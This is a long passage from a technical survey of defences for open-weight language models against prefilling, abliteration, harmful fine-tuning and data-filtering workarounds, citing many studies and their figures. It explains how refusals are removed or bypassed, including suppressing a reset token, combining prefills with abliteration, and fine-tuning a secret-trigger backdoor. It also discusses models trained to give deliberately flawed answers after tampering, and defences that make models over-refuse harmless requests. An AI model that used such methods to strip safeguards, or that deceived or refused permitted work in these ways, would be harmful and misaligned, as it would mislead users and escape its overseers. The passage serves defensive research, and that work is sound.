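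After this stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset only 0.2% of its replies to harmful requests. The second stage was preference training (DPO), in which the model learned to prefer resetting an unsafe reply over finishing it, and finishing a safe reply over resetting to an unsafe one. The reset rate then rose to 49.9%.

Prefills succeeded 85.0% of the time on a Llama 3 8B trained on the same data without resets, and 2.6% of the time on the backtracking model. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 50.4% to 11.6%. Backtracking also partly protected against repeated attempts without a prefill. With ten replies sampled for each harmful request, at least one was unsafe for 66% of requests on the ordinary Llama and 16% on the backtracking one.

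On the safety tests, resets delayed the first visible word by about a second and cut useful output per second by about 12%. Models almost never reset on ordinary requests, so most users would notice no delay. Later methods discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model return to the point where the problem began, which makes more sense than a full reset when one sentence in several pages is offensive. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model output the type of violation and how far to go back.

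### Examples placed before the request

An operator can also leave the weights and sampling unchanged and place a few invented exchanges before the user's request for the model to imitate. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of exchange: one in which the assistant plainly refuses a harmful question, and one in which it begins to comply, then writes "however" and refuses, much like a recovery example.

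Against a six-token prefill on AdvBench, the plain refusals lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna-13B only from 91.3% to 86.0%, while examples in which the reply changes direction lowered it to 4.0%. The model apparently needed such examples before it would change direction itself. They helped Mistral-7B much less, lowering the rate from 95.4% to 63.1%.

The protection was also weaker on other requests. On SorryBench, which covers 45 kinds of unsafe topic, the examples with a turn lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna-13B only from 64.4% to 49.1%. When Xue and colleagues combined the prefill with a jailbreak in the user's message, the success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 10% to between 72% and 78%. They generated only 65 tokens per answer, so they would not have seen a model refuse and later go back to complying.

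The examples also made most of the tested models refuse many harmless requests, and larger models were no better. Xue and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method, and suspect that models have seen too few such turns in their original training text to learn when one is appropriate. The examples contain only harmful questions, so they don't show the model when to continue answering.

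### Who has to run the check

All these methods depend on software or text around the weights, so someone running the model locally can leave them out, just as they can a separate filter. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no such method can guarantee safety when end users control the deployment. They recommend their method for servers whose operator controls the software.

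None of the papers on these methods evaluates omitting the check as an attack. A separate experiment is hardly necessary for Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor, because they don't change the weights, so an attacker who omits the check gets the same result as on the undefended model. In J-Anchor's 500-token test, that result was 83% to 94%.

Backtracking changes the weights, so a local runner who used the released model with default settings would still get a reset and a safe reply, although the deleted text would be visible. But the local runner can also change the probability of each token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not do this to the reset token, which is reasonable for a hosted service but false for a downloaded model. They lowered that probability themselves to see how much speed an operator could regain, and at the strongest setting the model became twice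 as unsafe on plain requests. They did not test this in combination with a prefill. Using one known token for the reset makes backtracking easy to train and measure, but it also gives a local runner a single token to suppress.

The checks still protect many deployments. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its staff can add a probe at little cost, even after fine-tuning the model. A hosting company that wants to keep prefilling for code completion or JSON can use a check to stop harmful continuations without blocking every prefill. A company that doesn't need prefills can reject them and use the checks mainly against attacks in the user's turn.

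Even when a model is hosted, an attacker may be able to download the same weights and practise attacks on them. Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested this by searching for text in the user's turn that would both draw out a harmful answer and prevent a reset. The search succeeded 21.0% of the time on Llama and 27.5% on Gemma. The papers on Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor report no comparable attack designed around the probe or the gate, so their low attack success rates apply to attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence.

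### Writing a correction into the weights

If a local runner can leave out a correction made in software, the developer might try to build it into the weights before release. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, do this with Rank-One Safety Injection, roughly the reverse of abliteration. They find the direction that separates a model's activations on 50 harmful requests from those on 50 harmless ones, then edit the weights once so that the model's layers add a little more of that direction to their output. The edit requires no training, and the edited model runs in any software without extra steps.

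The edited models refused more plain harmful requests, with the refusal rate rising from 81.3% to 99.5% for Yi-6B-Chat and from 98.2% to 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Jailbreaks in the user's turn also succeeded less often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate for one large set of jailbreaks fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Most models still answered at least 97% of ordinary instructions, though the rate for the smallest Qwen model fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. These instructions came from Alpaca, so they are a weak test of whether the models still answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

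Abu Shairah and colleagues report no prefill test and say the method should not serve as a standalone defence. Better refusal of plain requests is weak evidence that a model resists prefills. In their own results, the edit made an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B refuse every plain harmful request, but a well-known role-play jailbreak still succeeded 82.3% of the time.

The closest evidence on prefills comes from J-Anchor's comparisons, in which Yang and colleagues added a fixed refusal direction to the activations at one layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the success of the short prefill on StrongREJECT from 65.2% to 42.8%, but the model then refused 60.8% of harmless XSTest requests. With 500 inserted tokens, the attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time. On Gemma 4, adding the direction did not help even against the short prefill. Rank-One Safety Injection acts across many layers and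 might do better, but it shares the basic weakness of having no gate.

*The Safety Operator* (2026) explains why a fixed push works less well than a selective one. A fixed push moves the refusal threshold in the same direction for every input, so a developer who wants more refusals of harmful requests has to accept more refusals of harmless ones. A single direction may also miss part of the model's safety behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) points to evidence that several independent sets of directions contribute to refusal.

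A permanent edit therefore gives the local runner a safeguard that no software setting removes, but it loses the features that made J-Anchor effective, the gate and a correction that grows as refusal fades. Training is a more promising way to put such a conditional response into the weights. Consistency training already does something similar by teaching a model to give the same probabilities inside a prefill as it would have given before it. J-Anchor also takes its target from just before the inserted text, so a developer could try training a model to reproduce J-Anchor's refusals. The papers on J-Anchor and Rank-One Safety Injection do not test this.

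## When the attacker can also edit the weights

Resistance to every prefill offers little protection if the attacker can remove the model's refusals altogether. Someone who has the weights can do this cheaply by abliteration, which edits out the internal direction most associated with refusal, or by harmful fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful examples. Some defences make abliteration much less effective and others slow fine-tuning down, but no defence in this section reliably stops both.

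Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that abliteration takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that abliterated copies of almost every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release. If prefills fail, a person running the model locally can download a copy that someone else has already edited. Unless a prefill defence also survives editing, it mainly stops people who use the official release and don't look for an edited copy.

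### What the two attacks change

To abliterate a model, the attacker estimates its refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. The attack needs no training and no harmful answers, and it leaves most of the model's abilities intact. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that abliteration lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 68.0% to 67.0%.

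Harmful fine-tuning needs only a small set of example answers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the first few tokens of the reply most, because the model's error was largest there.

Kuo and colleagues argue that weight-editing attacks often just remove refusals and don't need to add harmful knowledge to the model.

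### Fine-tuning that the developer controls

If harmful fine-tuning works mainly by changing the first few tokens, limiting those changes should blunt it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning loss that holds some positions more tightly than others:

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ( βₜ × log [ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ] )

P₀ is the model before fine-tuning, P is the model in training, σ is the logistic function, and βₜ sets how tightly the loss holds position t. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by

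wₜ = 2 / ( 1 + (P/P₀)^βₜ )

At the start P equals P₀, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If training then makes a token ten times more likely, a β of 2 cuts the weight to 2/101, or about 0.02, and training almost stops raising that token's probability. With a β of 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could still learn new content but could hardly change how it began a reply.

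The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered after fine-tuning. The second attack uses training data that describe the model as an absolutely obedient agent. The third trains the model to refuse unless the request contains a secret trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary loss | Llama 2, constrained loss | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
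| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Secret trigger, when present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries (harmless) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Customers who fine-tune on legitimate data get nearly the same performance with the constrained loss as with the ordinary one. Llama 2 scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on dialogue summaries. The largest drop was in school mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

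The constraint works only if the developer runs the fine-tuning, since someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss. The tokens it protects are the ones a prefill replaces, so a company that fine-tunes models for its customers would still have to block prefills.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the point to every defence that acts during or after fine-tuning, since these all rely on central control of the process. For open-weight models, that leaves defences the developer builds in before release.

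### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

During training, TAR (tampering attack resistance) repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current model and measures how much more likely the attacked version is to give harmful answers than refusals. It then adjusts the model's actual weights so that an attacked version would be more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. A further term in the training loss preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text.

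SEAM tries to make the attack damage the model. Its loss includes

cos( g_harmful, g_harmless )

where g_harmful and g_harmless are the gradients of the model's errors on harmful and harmless answers. Fine-tuning moves the weights against a gradient to reduce the error. If the cosine is −1, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and a small step that improves harmful answers makes harmless ones worse. The attacker should end up with a model that is willing to help but no longer much use.

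Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen defences against attackers who edit the weights, including TAR and SEAM, and found that each was designed for a limited attacker, such as one who takes a fixed number of steps or changes the weights only slightly. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits.

They then tested six of the fifteen defences, though not TAR or SEAM, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attack fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release, with an average increase of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harm score. Some defences partly succeeded. One kept harm low throughout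 on Zephyr-7B, and in several runs harm rose only as the model lost general ability.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, trying 40 settings for each combination and ignoring any result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by more than 10%. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including ones with TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Every model's harm score rose above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. The researchers also cite a review of earlier work that found papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the most any defence has withstood in tests by outside teams is several hundred.

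Withstanding several hundred steps of fine-tuning is a real improvement on Llama 2, which held up badly against six. It might deter someone who has never trained a model and wants an answer to one question. But the attacker has to do the work only once, and everyone who downloads the resulting copy can skip it. A defence that merely delays fine-tuning therefore lasts until the first determined person publishes a modified copy.

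### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM also make a more basic assumption, that the attacker will fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker uses prefills or abliteration instead. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for two sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
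| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |

SEAM made the model refuse plain requests more often but barely hindered abliteration. The model still had its harmful knowledge, and abliteration made it accessible without any of the training steps that SEAM would have penalised.

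Prefilling looks weak in this table partly because the comparison is uneven. The team prefilled every response with the same generic agreement, the kind of opening that did badly in the survey by Struppek and colleagues. For abliteration, it tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When the team instead used separate requests to choose a single version in advance, abliteration of the SEAM model succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. Choosing five versions raised the HarmBench figure to 90%.

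The two attacks can also reinforce each other. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, a prefill alone succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests and abliteration alone on 41%, but together they succeeded on 80%. A developer who tested each attack only separately would have underestimated the risk.

TAR seems more resistant, but its version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original and 63.0% for SEAM. The evidence for its resistance is also inconsistent. For abliteration on HarmBench, the paper reports success rates of both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same full search. On BeaverTails, the success rate against TAR is 26% in the main experiment and 83% in a later one on the same base model.

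#### Rehearsing abliteration

Kuo's team proposes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. At each training step, ART simulates abliteration at the layer where it makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes a weight update that would make those answers less likely in the edited model, and applies that update to the unedited model. A second loss term trains ordinary refusals.

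On Gemma-3-1B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, of the prefill from 20% to 5%, and of the two combined from 96% to 67%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left harmful fine-tuning's unchanged at about 77%. Combining ART with TAR gave some of the best results in the experiment, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%.

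### Hiding the direction from the attacker

ART and DeepRefusal train a model to keep refusing after an attacker removes a direction, but the attacker can estimate a new direction from the hardened model. Other defences are designed to make such estimates unreliable.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and corrects later parts of the network so that they still respond properly. The method, AMRA, improved refusal after abliteration by 14.7 points on Gemma-2-9B but only 2.2 points on Llama-3-8B. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a strong decoy signal, so that abliteration removes the decoy and leaves refusal intact. According to Russinovich, an attacker who re-estimates the direction while accounting for the decoy still succeeds 65% of the time.

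*INSEP*, from a team at JPMorgan Chase, instead shrinks the difference that the attacker measures. For each request, the software takes the activation at the last token and records its position p along the estimated refusal direction. The separability of harmful and harmless requests at that layer is

d = ( mean p of harmful − mean p of harmless )² / ( variance of p for harmful + variance of p for harmless )

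Suppose harmful requests have an average position of 5, harmless ones have an average of 1, and both variances are 1. Then d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.1 and 2.9, d falls to 0.04/2 = 0.02, and the attacker finds almost no difference when comparing the two groups. Training can't lower d just by shrinking all the activations, because that reduces the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

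The full training loss is

λ_d × d/d₀ + λ_r × R + λ_c × C + λ_p × P

where d₀ is the separability before training and the λs are weights. The other three terms preserve behaviour. R measures how unlikely the model finds its own original refusals of harmful requests, and C does the same for its original answers to harmless ones. P is the recovery loss of Qi and colleagues, which asks for the same refusals after an inserted agreement. Without the behavioural terms, the model could make the two kinds of request inseparable by forgetting the difference between them.

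At each step, the software draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It also recalculates the direction every time, as an attacker would.

After this training, the model's activations still show which requests are harmful. In Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker's direction ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 99.7% of the time before training, but no more often than chance afterwards. A better linear classifier could still separate them almost perfectly. Removing that classifier's direction did not remove refusal either, and the harm score was only 0.036, so an attacker can detect harm in the activations without knowing what to edit.

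### Seven defences under five attacks

The same team compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, retraining each defence three times per model. They used five attacks. Four edit the weights, and these differ in how they estimate the refusal direction and how many directions they remove. One of the four is a public tool that automatically searches for the most effective edit. The fifth attack is a prefill. A classifier scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1.

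A low harm score can mean that the defence broke the model. The team therefore combines harm with other measures in a composite score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU after / MMLU before)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that answer the question. The overall score is the lowest of the three behavioural measures, so a model that produces gibberish scores low even if it rarely refuses.

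The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The composite uses average harm over all five attacks, of which the table shows three.

| Defence | Composite | Harm, standard abliteration | Harm, automated search | Harm, prefill | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | .865 | .052 | .171 | .022 | 1.000 |
| ART | .607 | .160 | .598 | .302 | .978 |
| Booster | .552 | .432 | .770 | .200 | .986 |
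| Latent adversarial training | .533 | .608 | .862 | .002 | .865 |
| None | .470 | .801 | .847 | .101 | .990 |
| Circuit breakers | .459 | .797 | .909 | .098 | .990 |
| AMRA | .419 | .041 | .048 | .117 | .538 |
| ReFAT | .292 | .734 | .847 | .528 | .987 |

For example, latent adversarial training scores .533, the product of three factors: .645 (one minus its average harm of .355), .833 (directness, its lowest behavioural measure) and .991 (the share of the original MMLU score it keeps). Judged by prefills alone, it would be the best defence in the table, with a harm score of .002. Under standard abliteration, its harm score is .608 and about one reply in seven is incoherent.

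#### Resistance to one attack and not another

Training against abliteration can make prefills more effective. ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusal directions during training, raised prefill harm on Qwen2.5-7B from .101 to .528. Adding INSEP's prefill term to ReFAT lowered it to .199, still worse than no defence. ART raised prefill harm to .302, although Kuo's team found that ART lowered prefill success on a small Gemma model. The two experiments differ in model, opening and judge, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold in a different setup.

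AMRA has the opposite weakness. Its harm under abliteration is the lowest in the table, but almost half of its replies are incoherent. On six of the eight models, at least one other defence had lower harm than INSEP, but always by damaging the model. For example, latent adversarial training reduced average harm on Llama-3.2-1B to .003 by making the model refuse 87% of harmless requests.

Circuit breakers did almost nothing on Qwen2.5-7B, much as in the tests by Chua and colleagues, but they were the second-best defence on Llama-3.2-1B. This difference is partly due to settings. The comparison ran every defence at its published defaults, and a search over 100 configurations raised the composite score of circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B to .763.

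INSEP had the highest average composite across all eight models at .799, followed by circuit breakers at .563 and ART at .556, while undefended models averaged .469. When attackers use whichever attack works best against each model, INSEP scores .741, ART .403 and the undefended models .170. INSEP had the highest composite on every model, and it also came first under the most effective attack on every model except Mistral-7B, where circuit breakers scored higher.

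The prefill term helped the model resist both prefilling and abliteration. Removing it on Qwen2.5-7B raised prefill harm from .022 to .062 and harm under standard abliteration from .052 to .270, though results also varied much more between training runs. This may be because recovery training gives the model a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the request's final activation, the only one that INSEP's separability term protects.

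The prefill test was mild. It used two forms of short opening, and the undefended Qwen2.5-7B scored only .101 under them. Neither form imitated a system message or cited invented research, the kinds of opening that worked best in the survey of 50 models. The test shows that INSEP can resist familiar openings and weight edits at once, which no other defence in the table managed without damaging the model, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who tries a hundred different openings.

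#### What the comparison leaves out

The most important omission from the comparison is harmful fine-tuning, which the team left out because the defences scored about the same in one small test on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps, INSEP's harm score was .717 and the undefended model's was .727. The other six ranged from .705 to .790. Under the worst weight edit on the same model, INSEP had scored .146 and the undefended model .832. The defences would therefore give almost no protection against an attacker who has harmful examples and can run 100 training steps.

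Some stronger forms of abliteration remain untested. Most of the attacks estimated the refusal direction from the same public collections of requests that INSEP trains on, though an attack on Llama-3.2-1B with requests from a different collection also failed. The team did not test an attacker who optimises the direction against the hardened model itself, and expects that someone may develop edits that don't rely on linear directions.

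INSEP normally hides the direction only at the last token of the request. When the attacker could also read the four tokens before it, the worst-case harm score on Llama-3.2-1B rose to .328. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced the score to .133 but took more than three times as many steps.

### Making a tampered model give wrong answers

Russinovich, at Microsoft Azure, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. A model trained with Fool's Gold refuses harmful requests as usual, but after abliteration it gives fluent, confident answers that contain a serious mistake. If many answers are wrong and the attacker can't tell which, they can't safely act on any of them.

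#### How the model learns to mislead

The developer first abliterates the original model and collects its answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests. The same abliterated model then rewrites each answer, changing one critical detail and leaving the rest and the tone alone. Training on these decoys minimises

E[ −log P_edited(decoy | x) ] + E[ −log P(refusal | x) ] + 2 × E[ KL( P(· | x′), P₀(· | x′) ) ]

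P_edited is the model in training with simulated abliteration applied, P is the same model without it, and P₀ is the original model. The first term teaches the wrong answer only in the edited state. The second preserves refusals in the unedited state, and the third keeps answers to harmless requests x′ close to the original model's. In a second stage, the software abliterates the current model, samples its answers, and uses preference training (DPO) to favour flawed answers over usable ones.

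An experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that a model can learn to behave differently once someone edits its weights. Russinovich taught the model to begin replies with a harmless, fixed marker word. With training under simulated abliteration, the probability of the marker was 0.5% before real abliteration and nearly 100% after it. With ordinary training, the probability was 78% before abliteration and 0.1% after.

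#### How often the answers are wrong

Seven of the eight tested models met Russinovich's preset targets on hazardous requests that they had not seen in training. The table shows the share of answers after a fresh abliteration that had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written. The last column gives the share of 24 requests for which an attacker could piece together a fully usable procedure from 64 answers.

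| Model | Flawed answers, original | Flawed answers, Fool's Gold | Usable procedure from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 73% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (missed the target) | 14% | 20% | – |

Flaws in half of Qwen3.5-27B's answers gave little protection against an attacker who compared many answers. The mistakes varied between answers while the correct details recurred, so combining the answers cancelled out the errors. Qwen3-14B repeated the same mistake more often, which could make the false version look like the consensus.

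These flaw rates come from a model judge, GPT-4.1. An expert who reviewed a sample blind confirmed 86% of its fatal-flaw verdicts but found fatal flaws in many answers it had passed, especially from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit of the defence.

#### Ways around the deception

When refusal was removed from Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning instead of abliteration, more than half of the answers still had fatal flaws, because the attack rewarded compliance and the decoy answers looked compliant. Fine-tuning the tampered model on correct, harmless material reduced the share of answers with fatal flaws from 83% to 42%, but it also made the answers vaguer, and the share of critical details that were correct stayed at about 16%.

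Fine-tuning on another uncensored model's answers to hazardous requests worked better. The flaw rate fell to 30%, and the share of correct details rose to 38%, against a 53% share in a tampered model that never had the defence. An attacker with a good second source can undo much of the deception. An attacker who can check details but not supply them has to work on every answer, whereas one person can wear down a model's resistance to fine-tuning on behalf of everyone else. Even when Russinovich allowed such an attacker to check every critical detail across 64 answers, only 42% of requests yielded a fully correct procedure.

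A prefill may avoid the decoys in Fool's Gold entirely. They are meant to appear only after someone edits the model, and Russinovich designed the unedited model to behave like the original. When jailbreaks in the user's turn got past the refusals of the defended Qwen3-14B, 19% of its answers had fatal flaws, about the same as for the original model. A prefill also leaves the weights unchanged, so it should produce answers like the original model's. A developer who uses Fool's Gold therefore still needs a separate defence against prefills. Without one, attackers will get more reliable answers from a prefill than from editing the weights, and with less effort.

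#### Objections to deliberate deception

A decoy procedure that doesn't work could still hurt the person who follows it or people nearby. In a review of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models contained changes that might increase the danger, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich concludes that safe deployment would need much stronger checks on the decoys than the study had.

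A tampered copy also gives its false answers to people who mean no harm, many of whom never learn how someone else modified the copy they downloaded. The errors can also spread beyond the intended subjects. The tampered Qwen3-14B gave flawed answers in tests on other harmful topics that involve a procedure. Even without tampering, the defended GPT-OSS-20B stated a wrong value about 5 percentage points more often on ordinary laboratory questions.

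The same technique could help a malicious developer hide false answers in a model that passes normal tests. It also protects only new releases, because an attacker who can get the original weights has no reason to use the defended ones. Russinovich has released no defended model, and says any release would need a notice warning users that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods.

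## Leaving dangerous knowledge out and deciding what to release

A prefill can elicit only what a model knows or can work out. If the model never learned a hazardous procedure, an attacker who gets past its refusals should get a vague or wrong answer. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out by filtering the training data, and this filtering has proved much harder to undo than safeguards added after training. But it works mainly for specialised scientific facts. For other dangers, developers have to decide whether to release the weights at all, on the assumption that refusals will fail.

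### Filtering the training data

O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two such terms stay in the training data. About 92% pass at this point.
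2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it considers hazardous. A public-health notice that mentions pathogens can therefore stay.

The stronger of the team's two filters removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training set, without using the classifier. The weaker one used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

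The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless but indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing the options. They scored lower than the unfiltered model when they could see the options, though circuit breakers lowered the score further. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of common sense and knowledge outside biology.

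The strongest evidence for filtering came from the team's attempts to undo it. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but quickly made circuit breakers ineffective.

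Even 10,000 steps is not much training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable text, which may be the larger obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. The need for such material would stop many individuals, but probably not a well-funded group, which could then publish the retrained model for everyone else.

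### What a prefill could get from a filtered model

No one seems to have tested prefills directly on filtered models. O'Brien's team gave its models no chat training, so they had no trained refusals for a prefill to bypass. The closest evidence comes from two attacks on the input. One supplied 16 worked questions and answers, and the other added text found by a computer search. The filtered models resisted both, especially when they could not see the answer options.

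The same is probably true of prefills, because a prefill supplies only the facts the attacker types. But a filtered model might still comply and write fluent, confident instructions with the crucial step wrong. Most prefill studies would count this as a successful attack, so their success rates would greatly understate the benefit of filtering.

An attacker can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

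A person running the model locally can connect it to a search engine, so this weakness matters in practice, but its size is unclear. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may hold for models, in which case a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with the whole web available. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

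### Later trials of filtering

Filtering has not always worked. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well on biology, perhaps because half of a large collection is still enough to learn the subject from.

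Filtering whole documents can also discard a lot of useful text to remove a few hazardous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead. One version replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder that the model isn't trained to predict, so the rest of the document remains useful.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins but no worse at others, and the effect was larger in bigger models. This is encouraging for biology, where developers usually release such models with open weights and there is no refusal training as a backup.

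### Why unlearning is weaker

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired, but the training may only block the usual ways of reaching that knowledge and leave it in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Because those examples didn't contain the knowledge that an attacker could then recover, it was evidently still in the weights.

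Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared filtering and unlearning directly, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web text and removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens. They also tested a way to suppress medical knowledge during the original training. After every 50 ordinary steps, one step on some of the removed documents changes the weights θ to

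θ + c × η × ∇L

where L is the model's error on medical text, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, η is the current learning rate and c is a multiplier of 3 or 5. Ordinary training has a minus sign here and reduces the error. The optimiser's adjustments are left out of this formula for simplicity.

The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The unlearning method, RMU, pushes the activations for medical text towards a random vector. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models they had already filtered.

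| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Unlearning added little to filtering at any model size, but suppression made the largest model 20 times as hard to retrain. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed to retrain that model are only about 0.01% of the text it was trained on.

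The two studies measure different things, so these figures are not directly comparable with O'Brien's 300 million tokens, though they look much worse for filtering. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models still scored lower than the filtered ones after further fine-tuning. The models are also small, and nobody knows whether the advantage of suppression would keep growing at the size of the models people use.

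### Harms that filtering cannot address

Filtering training data seems to remove knowledge better than it changes behaviour. In earlier experiments, models trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed sometimes resisted attacks less well after safety training than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the harm depends on precise facts found in few documents, such as a procedure for growing a pathogen. A model needs no such facts to write an insult or to try to help with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove. By the same reasoning, filtering should do little to prevent harassment, scam messages or propaganda, which an attacker can still obtain with a prefill.

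Some dangerous skills are also too useful to leave out. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an open question for filtering. They also ask whether a model can infer dangerous information from harmless documents that any filter would approve. If it can, a developer might find out only at the end of an expensive training run and have to start again.

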